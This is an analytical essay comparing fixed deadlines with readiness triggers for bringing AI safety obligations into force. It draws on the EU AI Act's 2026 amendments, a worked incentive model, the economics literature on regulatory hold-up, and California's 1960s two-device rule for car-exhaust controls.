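# Fixed Deadlines versus Readiness Triggers for Phasing In AI Safety Obligations

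## What a phase-in is and the two ways to start one

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed starting them instead some months after it had declared technical standards and other compliance aids available. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, both rejected the idea, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. They instead named 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields like hiring, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

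When lawmakers impose a safety duty that firms cannot meet immediately, they can set a date for it to take effect or wait until a readiness condition is met. The two rules give firms different incentives to spend on safety. The difference probably matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few firms that develop them, because those firms compete hard and have few settled standards to follow.

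### The parts of a phase-in

A phase-in is the period between a legal duty's adoption and the date it becomes binding, together with the rules for that period. The AI Act is a useful example, with several duties that fall on different parties. Its high-risk requirements cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and fall mainly on the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, have a separate set of duties.

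Each duty has its own start rule, the clause that fixes when it begins to bind. The start rule is separate from entry into force, the day the text becomes law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no firm had to do anything yet. Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, states that the 2026 amendment did not defer those model duties. So frontier developers got no delay on the part of the Act that concerns their models most directly.

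Products already on sale usually get a grace period. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new dates, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations or certification until it significantly changes the design. For example, the maker of a CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 would not have to comply on 2 December or afterwards unless it made such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How far the exemption weakens the start date depends on how often products change. Software firms revise their products constantly, so for many of them the exemption may be short, though that depends heavily on which changes regulators count as significant.

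The penalty for breaching a duty can also have its own start date. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 7% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, or 3% for breaches of the general-purpose model rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. Under the amended start clause, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter on general-purpose models applies from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for their developers applies only from the Act's general date, a year later. During those twelve months, the Commission could not fine these developers for breaching duties that were already binding.

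A firm deciding whether to spend money now also has to guess whether these rules will change. The Commission can alter some details of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, but it cannot move the start dates this way. Parliament and the Council had to pass a new law to move them, and the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old date.

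In the United States, more institutions share this power. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The proposal gave developers in California reason to wonder how long their state duties would last. Officials also make many decisions after a law has passed. Ziosi et al. (2026), writing in *Trust but Verify* a year after California's law passed, expect the state's choices in implementing it to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

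### Naming a day or waiting

A fixed deadline starts a duty on a set calendar date. Anyone can find the date in the statute, and the duty starts then without any further decision unless lawmakers intervene, as they did when they changed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2026 a week before it fell due.

Under a readiness trigger, the duty binds only after someone declares that the means of complying exist. The most basic difference from a deadline seems to be that inaction delays the duty instead of letting it start. People who want the duty to start have to obtain a declaration, whereas under a deadline it is the people who want delay who have to get the law changed. An official who is unsure, short of staff, or under pressure from industry can hold off the duty simply by not issuing the declaration.

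Drafters can limit that risk with a backstop date, when the duty binds even if the trigger has not fired. The rejected proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had one for each class of system. The duties would have bound six or twelve months, depending on the class, after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for one class and 2 August 2028 for the other. Parliament and the Council later adopted the same two dates as fixed deadlines.

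### Four meanings of "ready"

Anyone who drafts a readiness trigger has to say what must be ready, and there are at least four candidates.

A readiness trigger may depend on a technical standard. Laws like the AI Act state their requirements in general terms, so engineers need more detail on what to build and how to test it. In the EU, that detail usually comes from a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Harmonised standards can take a long time to produce. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October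 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

Requiring a working technology is more demanding than requiring a written standard, because a committee can write a standard for something that nobody can build. In 1960 California decided that exhaust controls on new cars would become compulsory only after a state board had certified two devices that worked. A frontier AI equivalent would be a duty to prove that a model has no hidden aims of its own. No developer has a dependable method for that, so the duty would not take effect until someone invented one.

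The obstacle may instead be a shortage of certifiers. Some products need a check by an outside body before sale. In the EU this is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the job. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists delays in designating these bodies among the bottlenecks that led to the amendment. A firm with a finished product and a published standard could still have to wait for certification. The amended Act eases this a little by letting bodies that already certify products under certain EU safety laws assess high-risk AI in those products, under some conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

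The regulator also has to be able to receive reports, keep the register of products and investigate complaints. Member states were late in setting up their authorities under the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office had too few staff. The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing employees.

These conditions can be met years apart, so a trigger that tests only one may fire while another is still unmet. The Commission justified its proposal by citing delays with both standards and national authorities. Yet the measures it named as possible grounds for declaring readiness were standards, common specifications (rules the Commission can write itself when standards are lacking) and its own guidelines. Under that wording, it could in principle have declared readiness while some countries still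 had no authority to enforce the rules. It also matters who influences each condition. Company engineers sit on standards committees and company laboratories develop the technology, while governments designate certifiers and staff the authorities.

### Readiness triggers and risk triggers

Under a risk trigger, a duty takes effect once a danger appears, for instance when a model reaches a set capability. Discussions of AI policy often call both risk triggers and readiness triggers simply "triggers", which causes confusion. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. A readiness trigger might start that duty when a government institute declares that a reliable test exists, while a risk trigger might start it for each model whose training used more than a set amount of computing.

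The AI Act contains a real example of the second kind. As adopted in 2024, it places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to belong to that class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter containing this threshold has a fixed deadline, so the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the threshold determines which models they cover.

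Risk triggers and readiness triggers are easiest to tell apart when they never fire. If a risk trigger never fires, and the measurement behind it is sound, the danger has not arrived and little has been lost. But a readiness trigger may never fire even though the danger is present, leaving no duty to address it. A law that relies on readiness therefore depends on the means of compliance arriving before the harm does. Proposals for frontier AI use both kinds of trigger, including capability thresholds.

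### What frontier duties contain, and what counts as safety investment

The laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them. Across laws and proposals more widely, four duties recur:

- A published safety framework, a document in which the developer states which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.
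- Evaluations, which are tests for those abilities and for the strength of the model's safeguards, before release and sometimes after.
- Reports to a public authority when something serious goes wrong.
- Security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Safety obligations differ a great deal in how much has to be ready before they can start. A firm can write and publish a safety framework next month. Incident reporting needs little more than an authority able to receive the reports. Evaluations and weight security are harder, because a test may miss the ability it is meant to detect and no one knows quite what it takes to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. A readiness trigger for a publication duty would therefore be met almost immediately, while one for a duty to show that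 a model is safe could go unmet for a very long time.

The duties also differ in how much safety investment they produce. Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm spends on reducing the harm its products may do, as distinct from paperwork that records compliance. A developer that hires lawyers to word its framework carefully raises its compliance costs without making its models safer. It makes a safety investment if it gives researchers several thousand chips for a month to look for ways around its safeguards, and then fixes what they find. The distinction is not always clear, because an incident log is paperwork but can help improve safety if an engineer spots a pattern in it.

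Official figures for the savings from delay tend to count administrative costs. The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes to the AI Act could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, and Niestadt gives the share due to the later high-risk dates as between €68 million and €204 million. These figures don't show whether firms would use the extra time to make their systems safer or would put off that work as well.

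### Why a race raises the stakes

A firm that does its safety work early loses some money in a slow-moving industry, but in a race it may fall behind its competitors. Suppose two developers are level, and thorough testing and repair would delay a release by three months. If only one does the work, it comes out three months behind, and customers, investors and staff may move to the other. If both do it at the same time, both are delayed but neither falls behind. Each might therefore be willing to do the work only if the other does it too. A legal duty can provide that assurance, but only from the day it binds, and only if each firm believes it will bind the other. The rule for starting the phase-in determines when the duty binds and whether firms believe it will.

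The shortage of chips makes the problem worse. Frontier developers never have as many as they want, and chips that are running safety tests are not training the next model. So even a firm with plenty of cash gives up some progress in the race when it invests in safety.

Delay is also more harmful when products change quickly. The EU postponed its rules for AI systems used in hiring, education and similar areas by sixteen months. A lift manufacturer might sell the same model for that long. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so an equal delay in their own obligations would let them release several generations of models with only the safety work they chose to do.

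None of this makes an early date good in itself. If a deadline arrives before anyone has a method that works, competing firms have good reason to all buy the cheapest thing that will pass at the same time. Firms also face pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity, which cost money. And a common start holds back only the firms that the law covers. A developer that does no business in the EU or in the American states with frontier laws can ignore all of these dates, and its rivals know that when they decide how much time they can take.

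## How the start rule changes a firm's reason to invest

A developer that expects a new safety duty has to decide, often years ahead, whether to pay for research that might let it comply. Its choice depends on what the research costs, how likely it is to succeed and what the firm could lose if it has nothing ready. It also depends on the start rule, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

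### A worked example

Suppose the research costs K = $20 million and has a probability q = 0.5 of producing a working method. Complying with the duty then costs a further C = $30 million. If the duty binds and the firm has no method, it loses D = $230 million from fines, withdrawn products and departing customers. Let p be the firm's own estimate of the probability that the government will enforce the date.

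Under a fixed deadline, a firm that does no research expects to lose 230p. A firm that does the research pays 20 at once and, if the government enforces the date, has an even chance of paying 30 and an even chance of losing 230. Its gain from investing is therefore

p·q·(D − C) − K = 100p − 20.

The firm invests in research only if it thinks the probability of enforcement, p, exceeds 0.2. If it is sure of enforcement, investing gains it 80. If it thinks p is 0.1, investing loses it 10 on average, so it risks enforcement instead.

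Now replace the date with a readiness trigger, and suppose that nobody but the firm can develop the method that trips it. If the firm does nothing, the duty never binds and costs it nothing. If it does the research, it pays 20 and has an even chance of paying another 30 to comply with a duty that its own success brought into force. Investing yields

−q·C − K = −35,

so the firm waits. D has dropped out of the formula, because the duty cannot bind while the firm is unready. Lawmakers could triple the fines and the firm would still wait.

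An outside supplier has different reasons to invest. If a company selling safety tools would earn 100 when the trigger fired, it would gain q·100 − K = 30 from the same research, so it would invest. California's trigger for exhaust controls depended on such suppliers in the 1960s.

The supplier needs enough customers to make success worth at least 40 to it. One developer would spend only 30 on complying, so a supplier with a single customer might well stay out. The supplier also needs an official to declare the method ready. If it puts the chance of that at d, its gain falls to 50d − 20, and it stays out when d is below 0.4. Under a fixed deadline, the calculation is the same with p in place of d. A trigger therefore still has a credibility problem, but the doubt is about whether an official will declare the method ready, rather than whether the government will enforce a deadline.

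A backstop date changes the regulated firm's sums. Suppose that the firm again puts the chance of enforcement on that date at p. Doing nothing now costs it 230p. If it does the research, it pays 20, and then success costs it 30 for certain while failure costs it 230p. The gain from investing is

q·(p·D − C) − K = 115p − 35,

which is positive once p passes roughly 0.3.

| Chance that the government enforces the date | Gain under a fixed deadline | Gain under a trigger only the firm can trip | Gain under that trigger plus a backstop |
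|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −35 | −23.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | −35 | −6.25 |
| 0.5 | 30 | −35 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 80 | −35 | 80 |

When enforcement is certain, the backstop works as well as a fixed deadline. When enforcement is uncertain, it works somewhat less well, because a firm that succeeds must pay 30 to meet a duty that the government might otherwise have dropped. A firm that can keep its results secret avoids this disadvantage. It does the research, waits for the backstop and gains 100p − 20, as it would under a fixed deadline, but then the trigger does not make the duty start any earlier.

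### Why firms doubt the date

The example treats p as outside the firm's control, but firms can lower it. If a whole industry is unprepared at the deadline, the government must either close the industry or postpone the rule, and firms know it will probably postpone. Economists call such a rule time-inconsistent, meaning that the government benefits from threatening enforcement in advance but no longer wants to enforce the rule when the deadline arrives.

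Kleit's *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988) models how a government might enforce such a rule anyway. A firm makes early improvements, learns whether the government will hold it to the standard, and then makes up any shortfall with last-minute changes, which generally cost more. The regulatory bureau always wants to enforce the rule because the legislators who oversee the bureau championed it. The government's chief executive weighs the cost to the whole country and would sometimes grant relief, but the firm doesn't know whether the executive is strong enough to overrule the bureau.

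In this model firms either make the full early investment or miss the standard by a wide margin, because even an executive able to grant relief would enforce against a near miss. When the government cares about the future almost as much as the present, firms invest fully only if they put the chance of a strong executive below about 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the cost of late changes. When the government cares little about the next period, as it might just before an election, that threshold falls to between 0.15 and 0.2. Once the executive has granted relief, firms know they can get it again and make no early investment towards the next standard. If Kleit is right, AI firms probably trust the EU's new high-risk dates less than they trusted the old one, although the Commission blamed the delay on late standards and late national authorities.

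To include this behaviour in the worked example, suppose the government would certainly enforce against firms that had done the research, whether or not it succeeded, but might relent if no firm had tried. Research then costs a firm 150 on average (20, plus an even chance of 30 or 230). Doing nothing costs, on average, 230 times the chance that the government enforces when no firm has tried. The firm invests only if that chance is above 0.65, compared with 0.2 before.

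If the government excused firms that tried and failed, research would cost only 35 on average, and the threat against idle firms would need a probability of just over 0.15. A suspension clause, which lets officials postpone a fixed deadline when stated conditions are met, could therefore strengthen the incentive if it rewarded only real effort. But half-hearted research is hard to distinguish from honest research that failed.

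Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, treated the same standoff as a form of hold-up, in which firms withhold an irreversible investment to force the regulator to drop the rule. They found that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem but that tradeable permits can, even if no firm ever trades one. Datta and Somanathan (2016), in *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment*, found conditions under which a quota with tradeable permits induces research and a tax does not. A firm that invests can presumably sell permits to firms that did not, which makes it harder for firms to hold out together. The equivalent for AI safety is not obvious, because there is no natural unit to trade.

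A simpler remedy is to make delay hard to grant. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared American rules on car emissions and airbags, and argued that how officials implement a demanding rule strongly affects the technology that results. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise their argument about credibility: the environmental agency depended on Congress for delays, while the car-safety agency could postpone its own standards, and emission control advanced further. Lee and colleagues thought this explanation incomplete, since the two technologies also differed in complexity and in how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers.

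Rigid rules can also lose credibility. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a 2008 book that cites Gerard and Lave's work on the 1970 Clean Air Act. GM and Ford invested heavily after the Act passed, but Chrysler may not have, because it believed that regulators with so few administrative options would never enforce it. Firms under the same law may therefore have held quite different values of p.

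When firms expect a rule to hold, they seem to start work before it takes effect. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied sulphur controls for power plants and found that both regulation and the anticipation of it stimulated invention. They also found that regulation induced more invention than public research spending did.

### Hiding progress and waiting together

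A firm may also hold back because good results can lead to stricter rules. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, compare such firms to prisoners of war, who know that the camp will raise their workload if they work hard at first. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied the idea to carmakers. An industry that chooses its research jointly has reason to underinvest when the regulator does not know what the industry could achieve.

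The theory is mostly about how strict a rule will be, but it also applies to when a rule starts. An ordinary regulator might tighten a standard after seeing good research, but under a readiness trigger the law requires the duty to begin in response to it.

Competition can weaken the ratchet. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled a regulator who announces a standard, watches firms innovate, revises the standard and then leaves them to compete. Puller compared this with a regulator who could commit to the original standard:

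| Industry | Can the regulator commit? | Standard (share of pollution removed) | Innovation by each firm | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

In Puller's model, a monopolist does no research if the regulator has not committed to a standard in advance. With two firms, the lack of commitment makes little difference, because if one holds back, the other can innovate, prompt a stricter standard and raise its rival's costs. When one firm has moderately lower compliance costs than the other, it does more research without commitment than with it. Puller warns that these results depend on the model's particular functions and numbers.

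In the worked example, a rival has an effect similar to that of a backstop date. Suppose two developers can each trip the trigger, and whichever lacks a method when it fires loses 230. If one developer expects the other to trip it with probability r, its gain from research is 115r − 35, the same as under a backstop date enforced with probability r. If each expects the other to do the research, r is 0.5, the gain is 22.5 and both invest. If each expects the other to do none, r is zero and neither invests. Either outcome can persist, but the firms much prefer the one in which neither invests, because it costs them nothing, while investing costs each of them 92.5 on average when both do it.

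So developers have a motive to agree with one another to hold back innovation. Puller notes that a joint research venture could be used to suppress innovation if members did all their research through it, although they keep their incentive to innovate if they are free to do independent work alongside it. A shared safety institute run by the main AI companies could raise the same concern if it were the only place where they worked on a method named in a trigger.

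Copying can also remove the competitive motive. In Puller's two-firm case, innovation fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's technology leaked to the other, and to zero at 80%. In the worked example, a rival that can copy the method pays 30 instead of losing 230, so no firm has to fear being left behind. In AI safety, the public benefits when a developer publishes a method that others can use, but under a readiness trigger this would give each developer more reason to let somebody else find it.

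A firm that owns its method may want the rule. Puller recounts the case of Unocal, an oil company that presented research on cleaner petrol to California's regulators in June 1991. That November, the regulators adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's patent claims. Unocal did not announce its plan to collect royalties until 1995, and courts later let it charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. The case shows what a supplier's prize of 100 can look like in practice, and it suggests that whoever decides when a method is ready should ask who owns it.

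Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné proposed a different way to keep a single firm working, by making the start uncertain. In their model the firm must complete two stages of development. Before each attempt the government may impose the strict standard by surprise, and the firm's worst outcome is to face the standard before it has finished. If development is cheap enough, the firm needs no threat. If it is too expensive, the government regulates at once. In between, the government threatens to regulate with a probability just high enough to keep the firm working some of the time, and reduces the threat as the firm makes progress.

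They also found that the more the government valued a successful home-grown technology, the less the firm worked, so governments that care "too much too openly" about competitiveness end up as hostages. Unlike the worked example, their model assumes that the firm does best when the rule arrives after it has succeeded, since it then leads in the new technology. It is unclear whether frontier developers would see a safety rule that way, and the answer may differ between companies.

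Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology modelled a regulator that becomes more likely to tighten a standard as more firms can meet it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020), such a rule spurred development better than one that ignored how many firms were ready. This doesn't support a trigger that only one firm can trip, because firms in the model have to worry about what other firms will do. Their rule also raises the odds of regulation gradually, whereas a readiness trigger usually imposes no duty until readiness is declared. The researchers also cautioned that under intense competition, very aggressive regulation may discourage firms from developing the technology at all, a risk that applies to fixed dates too.

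### Deadlines for the officials who must act

Officials have to activate a readiness trigger, so it matters how well they keep to time. Most legal scholarship on deadlines concerns this question rather than deadlines for firms. *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. In comments to the US budget office, Gersen and O'Connell reported that between 1995 and 2008, significant rules took an average of 487 days from proposal to completion with a deadline and 508 days without one. The gap was wider for routine rules, which took 311 days with a deadline and 395 without. These averages exclude rules that agencies never finished.

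Agencies also miss their deadlines. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites Gersen and O'Connell's finding that agencies finished an average of 386 days late. It also cites a government audit in which the Environmental Protection Agency was late on 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines across federal agencies. Congress is partly to blame, because it can set impossible deadlines for political reasons. After the financial crisis, it ordered agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 they had written 224.

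Giving the official a deadline to decide is a weak fix for readiness triggers, because if the official misses the deadline, the duty still doesn't start. A backstop date on which the firm's duty starts automatically is more reliable because it needs no declaration, although firms may reasonably complain if that date arrives before the regulator has told them what to do.

Rushing agencies can also do harm. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline more often issued interim rules without the usual public comment, and they warned of lower-quality decisions. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, a study of healthcare and homeland security rules, links statutory deadlines to poorer economic analysis. Declaring too hastily that a safety test works could do more harm than declaring it late, since developers would then rely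 on a test that might not work. Wu would reward agencies for speed with lighter court review of rules finished on time, but concedes that they might then make worse choices.

### The case against an early date

Delaying a safety duty can avoid wasted spending when knowledge is growing, but the delay is worthwhile only if the risk is mild. Suppose only one of two candidate safety methods works, and someone will find out which within a year. A duty that binds now makes each firm spend 30 on one of them. Half the firms choose wrongly and have to spend 30 again, so acting now costs an extra 15 per firm on average. In return, the other half are protected a year sooner. If a working method prevents harm worth h per firm each year, the early duty is worth having only if 0.5h exceeds 15, or h exceeds 30.

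The calculation assumes that the answer will be found within the year whether or not the duty binds. That may happen if independent scientists are working on the question. But if only the firms waiting for the trigger can settle it, they have little reason to look for the answer, and nobody will know any more a year later.

In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, argues for waiting to regulate AI. It says that regulating early gives up the chance to learn from experience, and that rigid rules leave industries stuck with old ways of working. It believes American telecoms regulation did this by delaying digital networks and mobile phones. Its main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred most rules protecting passengers until 2023 unless a serious accident happened first. The industry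 then flourished, and the regulator now has flight data to work from.

The spaceflight law is a weaker precedent for AI than ICLE suggests, because passengers had to give informed consent and the regulator kept its powers to protect everyone else. People harmed by a misused AI model will mostly not have agreed to anything. The law also set an end date for the waiting period, so it doesn't support an open-ended readiness trigger. To show that premature regulation is expensive, ICLE cites an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws could cost firms over $1 trillion in a decade, but that is the cost of conflict between state laws, not of acting early.

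A fixed deadline can also lead a firm to invest in the wrong thing. Suppose a consultant offers the firm in the worked example a set of documents for 5 that will certainly satisfy an inspector but make no model safer. Buying them gains the firm 230p − 5, against 100p − 20 for real research, so it prefers the documents at every value of p, and stronger enforcement widens the gap. Unless the inspector can distinguish a working method from a good-looking one, a fixed deadline may produce a great deal of compliance but very little safety investment. Real research can also fail to produce useful results. ITIF (2011), an American technology think tank, warns that innovation done for compliance may yield "dud" products, and Lee and colleagues list costly or failed technology among the risks of forcing its development.

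It is hard to tell in advance how often this happens. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) reviews the research and finds twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, none of them sufficient. Firms need to see a promising technical route, have money to spare and face a credible threat that higher authorities are unlikely to relax. In Hart's view, California's 1990 electric-car mandate overreached because carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. But power companies that predicted sulphur controls would bankrupt them were wrong, because the equipment proved inexpensive. Regulators hear much the same protest in both cases, so they have to judge the technology without relying on the industry's word.

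Early dates may also favour large firms, because research costs about the same for a company of any size. Take a developer a tenth as large as the one in the example, with C = 3 and D = 23. If the research still costs 20, its gain is 10p − 20, a loss even when enforcement is certain. It will do no research, and when the date comes it must buy a method, leave the market or hope for lenient enforcement. Hart reports that many studies find that regulation favours larger companies, which can afford the specialists needed to comply, though it can also create demand that attracts new firms selling ways to comply. Small developers would then depend on those firms, or on a larger rival willing to license its method.

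## California's two-device trigger, 1960 to 1966

The readiness trigger in California's 1960 law on car exhaust grew out of a legal objection. Scientists had begun to blame cars for Los Angeles's smog, and in October 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, asked the county's lawyer whether it could require pollution controls on new cars. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology on a motoring history site, the lawyer replied that until a "satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market" such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void". On that view, the county had to wait for someone to invent a device, and the companies best placed to do so were the carmakers that would then have to install it.

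Hahn wrote to the carmakers for years, asking when a device would be ready. In April 1958 a Chrysler engineer answered that the company did not think it possible to set a "realistic deadline date" for exhaust devices. A General Motors vice-president wrote that "the solution cannot be ordered by legislation".

### The 1960 law

In 1959 the state health department set exhaust limits of 275 parts per million for hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 1.5% for carbon monoxide. These were 80% and 60% below the emissions of a typical car without controls, but carmakers did not yet have to meet them. The Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Act, which Governor Pat Brown signed on 28 April 1960, set the rule for when controls would become mandatory. It created a state board to certify control devices. One year after the board certified two, the state would stop registering most new cars that lacked one, and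 used cars would follow in stages. The act set no date for the requirement to begin if the board did not certify two devices.

In January 1961 the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) noted that more than 50 firms and individuals had asked for application forms, and it raised the possibility of early certification. The board hoped to certify more than two devices so that competition would lower prices. But under the act, the board also had to consider a device's cost and durability as well as its emissions, and it promised not to certify anything without "complete assurance" that the device served the buying public. A cautious board could have used that promise to delay the duty for a very long time.

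### The carmakers' common front

The carmakers had already arranged not to compete over smog controls. In 1955, through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, they signed a cross-licensing agreement that required members to share certain emission-control technology royalty-free. Such sharing weakens the incentive to invent, as in Puller's model. In January 1958, after Ford had publicised its work on a catalyst, the association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device, so that no company could gain a publicity advantage.

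In November 1959 the association also announced a cheaper measure than exhaust control. Cars sold in California would carry a valve, costing buyers about $10, that fed gases leaking from the crankcase back into the engine. In a memorandum that a grand jury later obtained, the research director of American Motors wrote that the timing might "possibly slow down any regulatory action". The valve reduced pollution, but the board estimated that only 10% to 25% of vehicle pollutants came from the crankcase.

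Chrysler strained the common policy. In March 1962 its engineers concluded that a leaner fuel mixture and altered ignition timing, which it sold as the Cleaner Air Package, could meet the California limits fairly cheaply. That November Chrysler announced that it would test the package on production cars, and other members privately criticised it. In January 1964 Los Angeles County, which ran 4,000 vehicles, said it would buy only Chryslers that had the package. Ford's president complained that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers", and Ford began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county. A large customer had got both carmakers to act before any law required them to.

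By then the association expected the board to approve two devices soon. On 17 January 1964 its engineering committee resolved that members should "adopt the goal" of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. In March the committee's secretary suggested a response in case the board approved two catalytic converters, which use a chemical coating to burn off pollutants. The companies could plead that they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 models, and until then should "shrug it off or ignore it". The next day the association announced its 1967 target. In effect, the industry was trying to replace the state's trigger with its own date.

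### Outsiders trip the rule

On 17 June 1964 the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board approved four devices: three catalytic converters and an afterburner that burned the exhaust in a flame. All came from partnerships of outside suppliers. The board's *Resolutions Index* and later resolutions show when each system entered and left the approval process.

| System | Applied | Approved |
|---|---|---|
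| Arvin and Universal Oil Products, catalytic converter | 16 February 1961 | 17 June 1964 |
| American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, afterburner | 7 March 1961 | 17 June 1964 |
| W. R. Grace and Norris Thermador, catalytic converter | 15 May 1961 | 17 June 1964 |
| Walker and American Cyanamid, catalytic converter | 14 September 1961 | 17 June 1964 |
| Chrysler, Cleaner Air Package | 11 July 1963 | 18 November 1964 |
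| Ford, air injection | 1 September 1964 | 14 July 1965 |
| General Motors, air injection | 5 October 1964 | 14 July 1965 |
| American Motors, air injection | 28 October 1964 | 14 July 1965 |

Ford and General Motors had described their air-injection systems, which pump fresh air into the exhaust to burn off leftover fuel, at an engineering meeting in March 1962. They applied for approval only after the suppliers' devices were approved in June, which made the requirement certain, and both filed within four months. That timing is what one would expect if they had held back to avoid triggering the requirement themselves, though the systems may not have been ready earlier.

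The suppliers waited about three years for an answer, and the board probably caused some of the delay. It had to develop its test procedures from scratch, and until it had approved two devices it accepted exhaust tests only from the state's own laboratory in Los Angeles. Its staff reported that they lacked adequate data on the afterburner's life beyond 12,000 miles, complete plans for servicing it and a firm price, but they recommended approval on condition that the makers sent in monthly progress reports. A stricter reading of "complete assurance" would have failed the afterburner, and equal strictness towards the converters would have kept the trigger from being met. *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*, in the British magazine Commercial Motor, reported the manufacturers' estimates of £18 to £43 for an installed device.

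On 12 August, eight weeks after the approvals, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would meet the limits on most of their 1966 models after all. The board congratulated them the same day. It later exempted models that made up about 2% of expected sales, reasoning that no one had a practical way to control their emissions.

### What the suppliers received

No carmaker fitted any of the four approved devices to a new car. The carmakers all used their own systems or technology available through the 1955 agreement. The suppliers had created a market, but the act did not reserve any of it for them, so they never received the reward that attracted the supplier in the worked example.

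The suppliers' approvals soon lost most of their value too. In 1965 the legislature declined to make owners have exhaust controls serviced, and the board doubted that the suppliers' devices would meet the limits after a year without servicing. That September it ruled that their certificates for new cars would count only if the state introduced compulsory servicing. The ruling covered certificates issued before 13 July 1965, so it did not affect the Ford, General Motors and American Motors systems approved on 14 July, although these also came with annual maintenance recommendations. The board attributed its decision to the change in the law. The carmakers' lawyers reprinted the resolution for the Supreme Court in *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971) and called it "effective decertification" of the outsiders' controls. The duty itself stayed in force because the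 carmakers by then had approved systems.

The suppliers developing catalytic converters shelved their programmes, according to *Time for a U-Turn* (Cooke, 2017), a critical history of the car industry from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. No production car had a converter until the 1975 model year. In July 1967 the state health department observed that by rejecting the outsiders' technology, the carmakers had removed much of their own incentive to develop better devices. The threat of having to buy other companies' devices had pushed the carmakers to act in 1964, but it largely disappeared once they did.

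### The antitrust case

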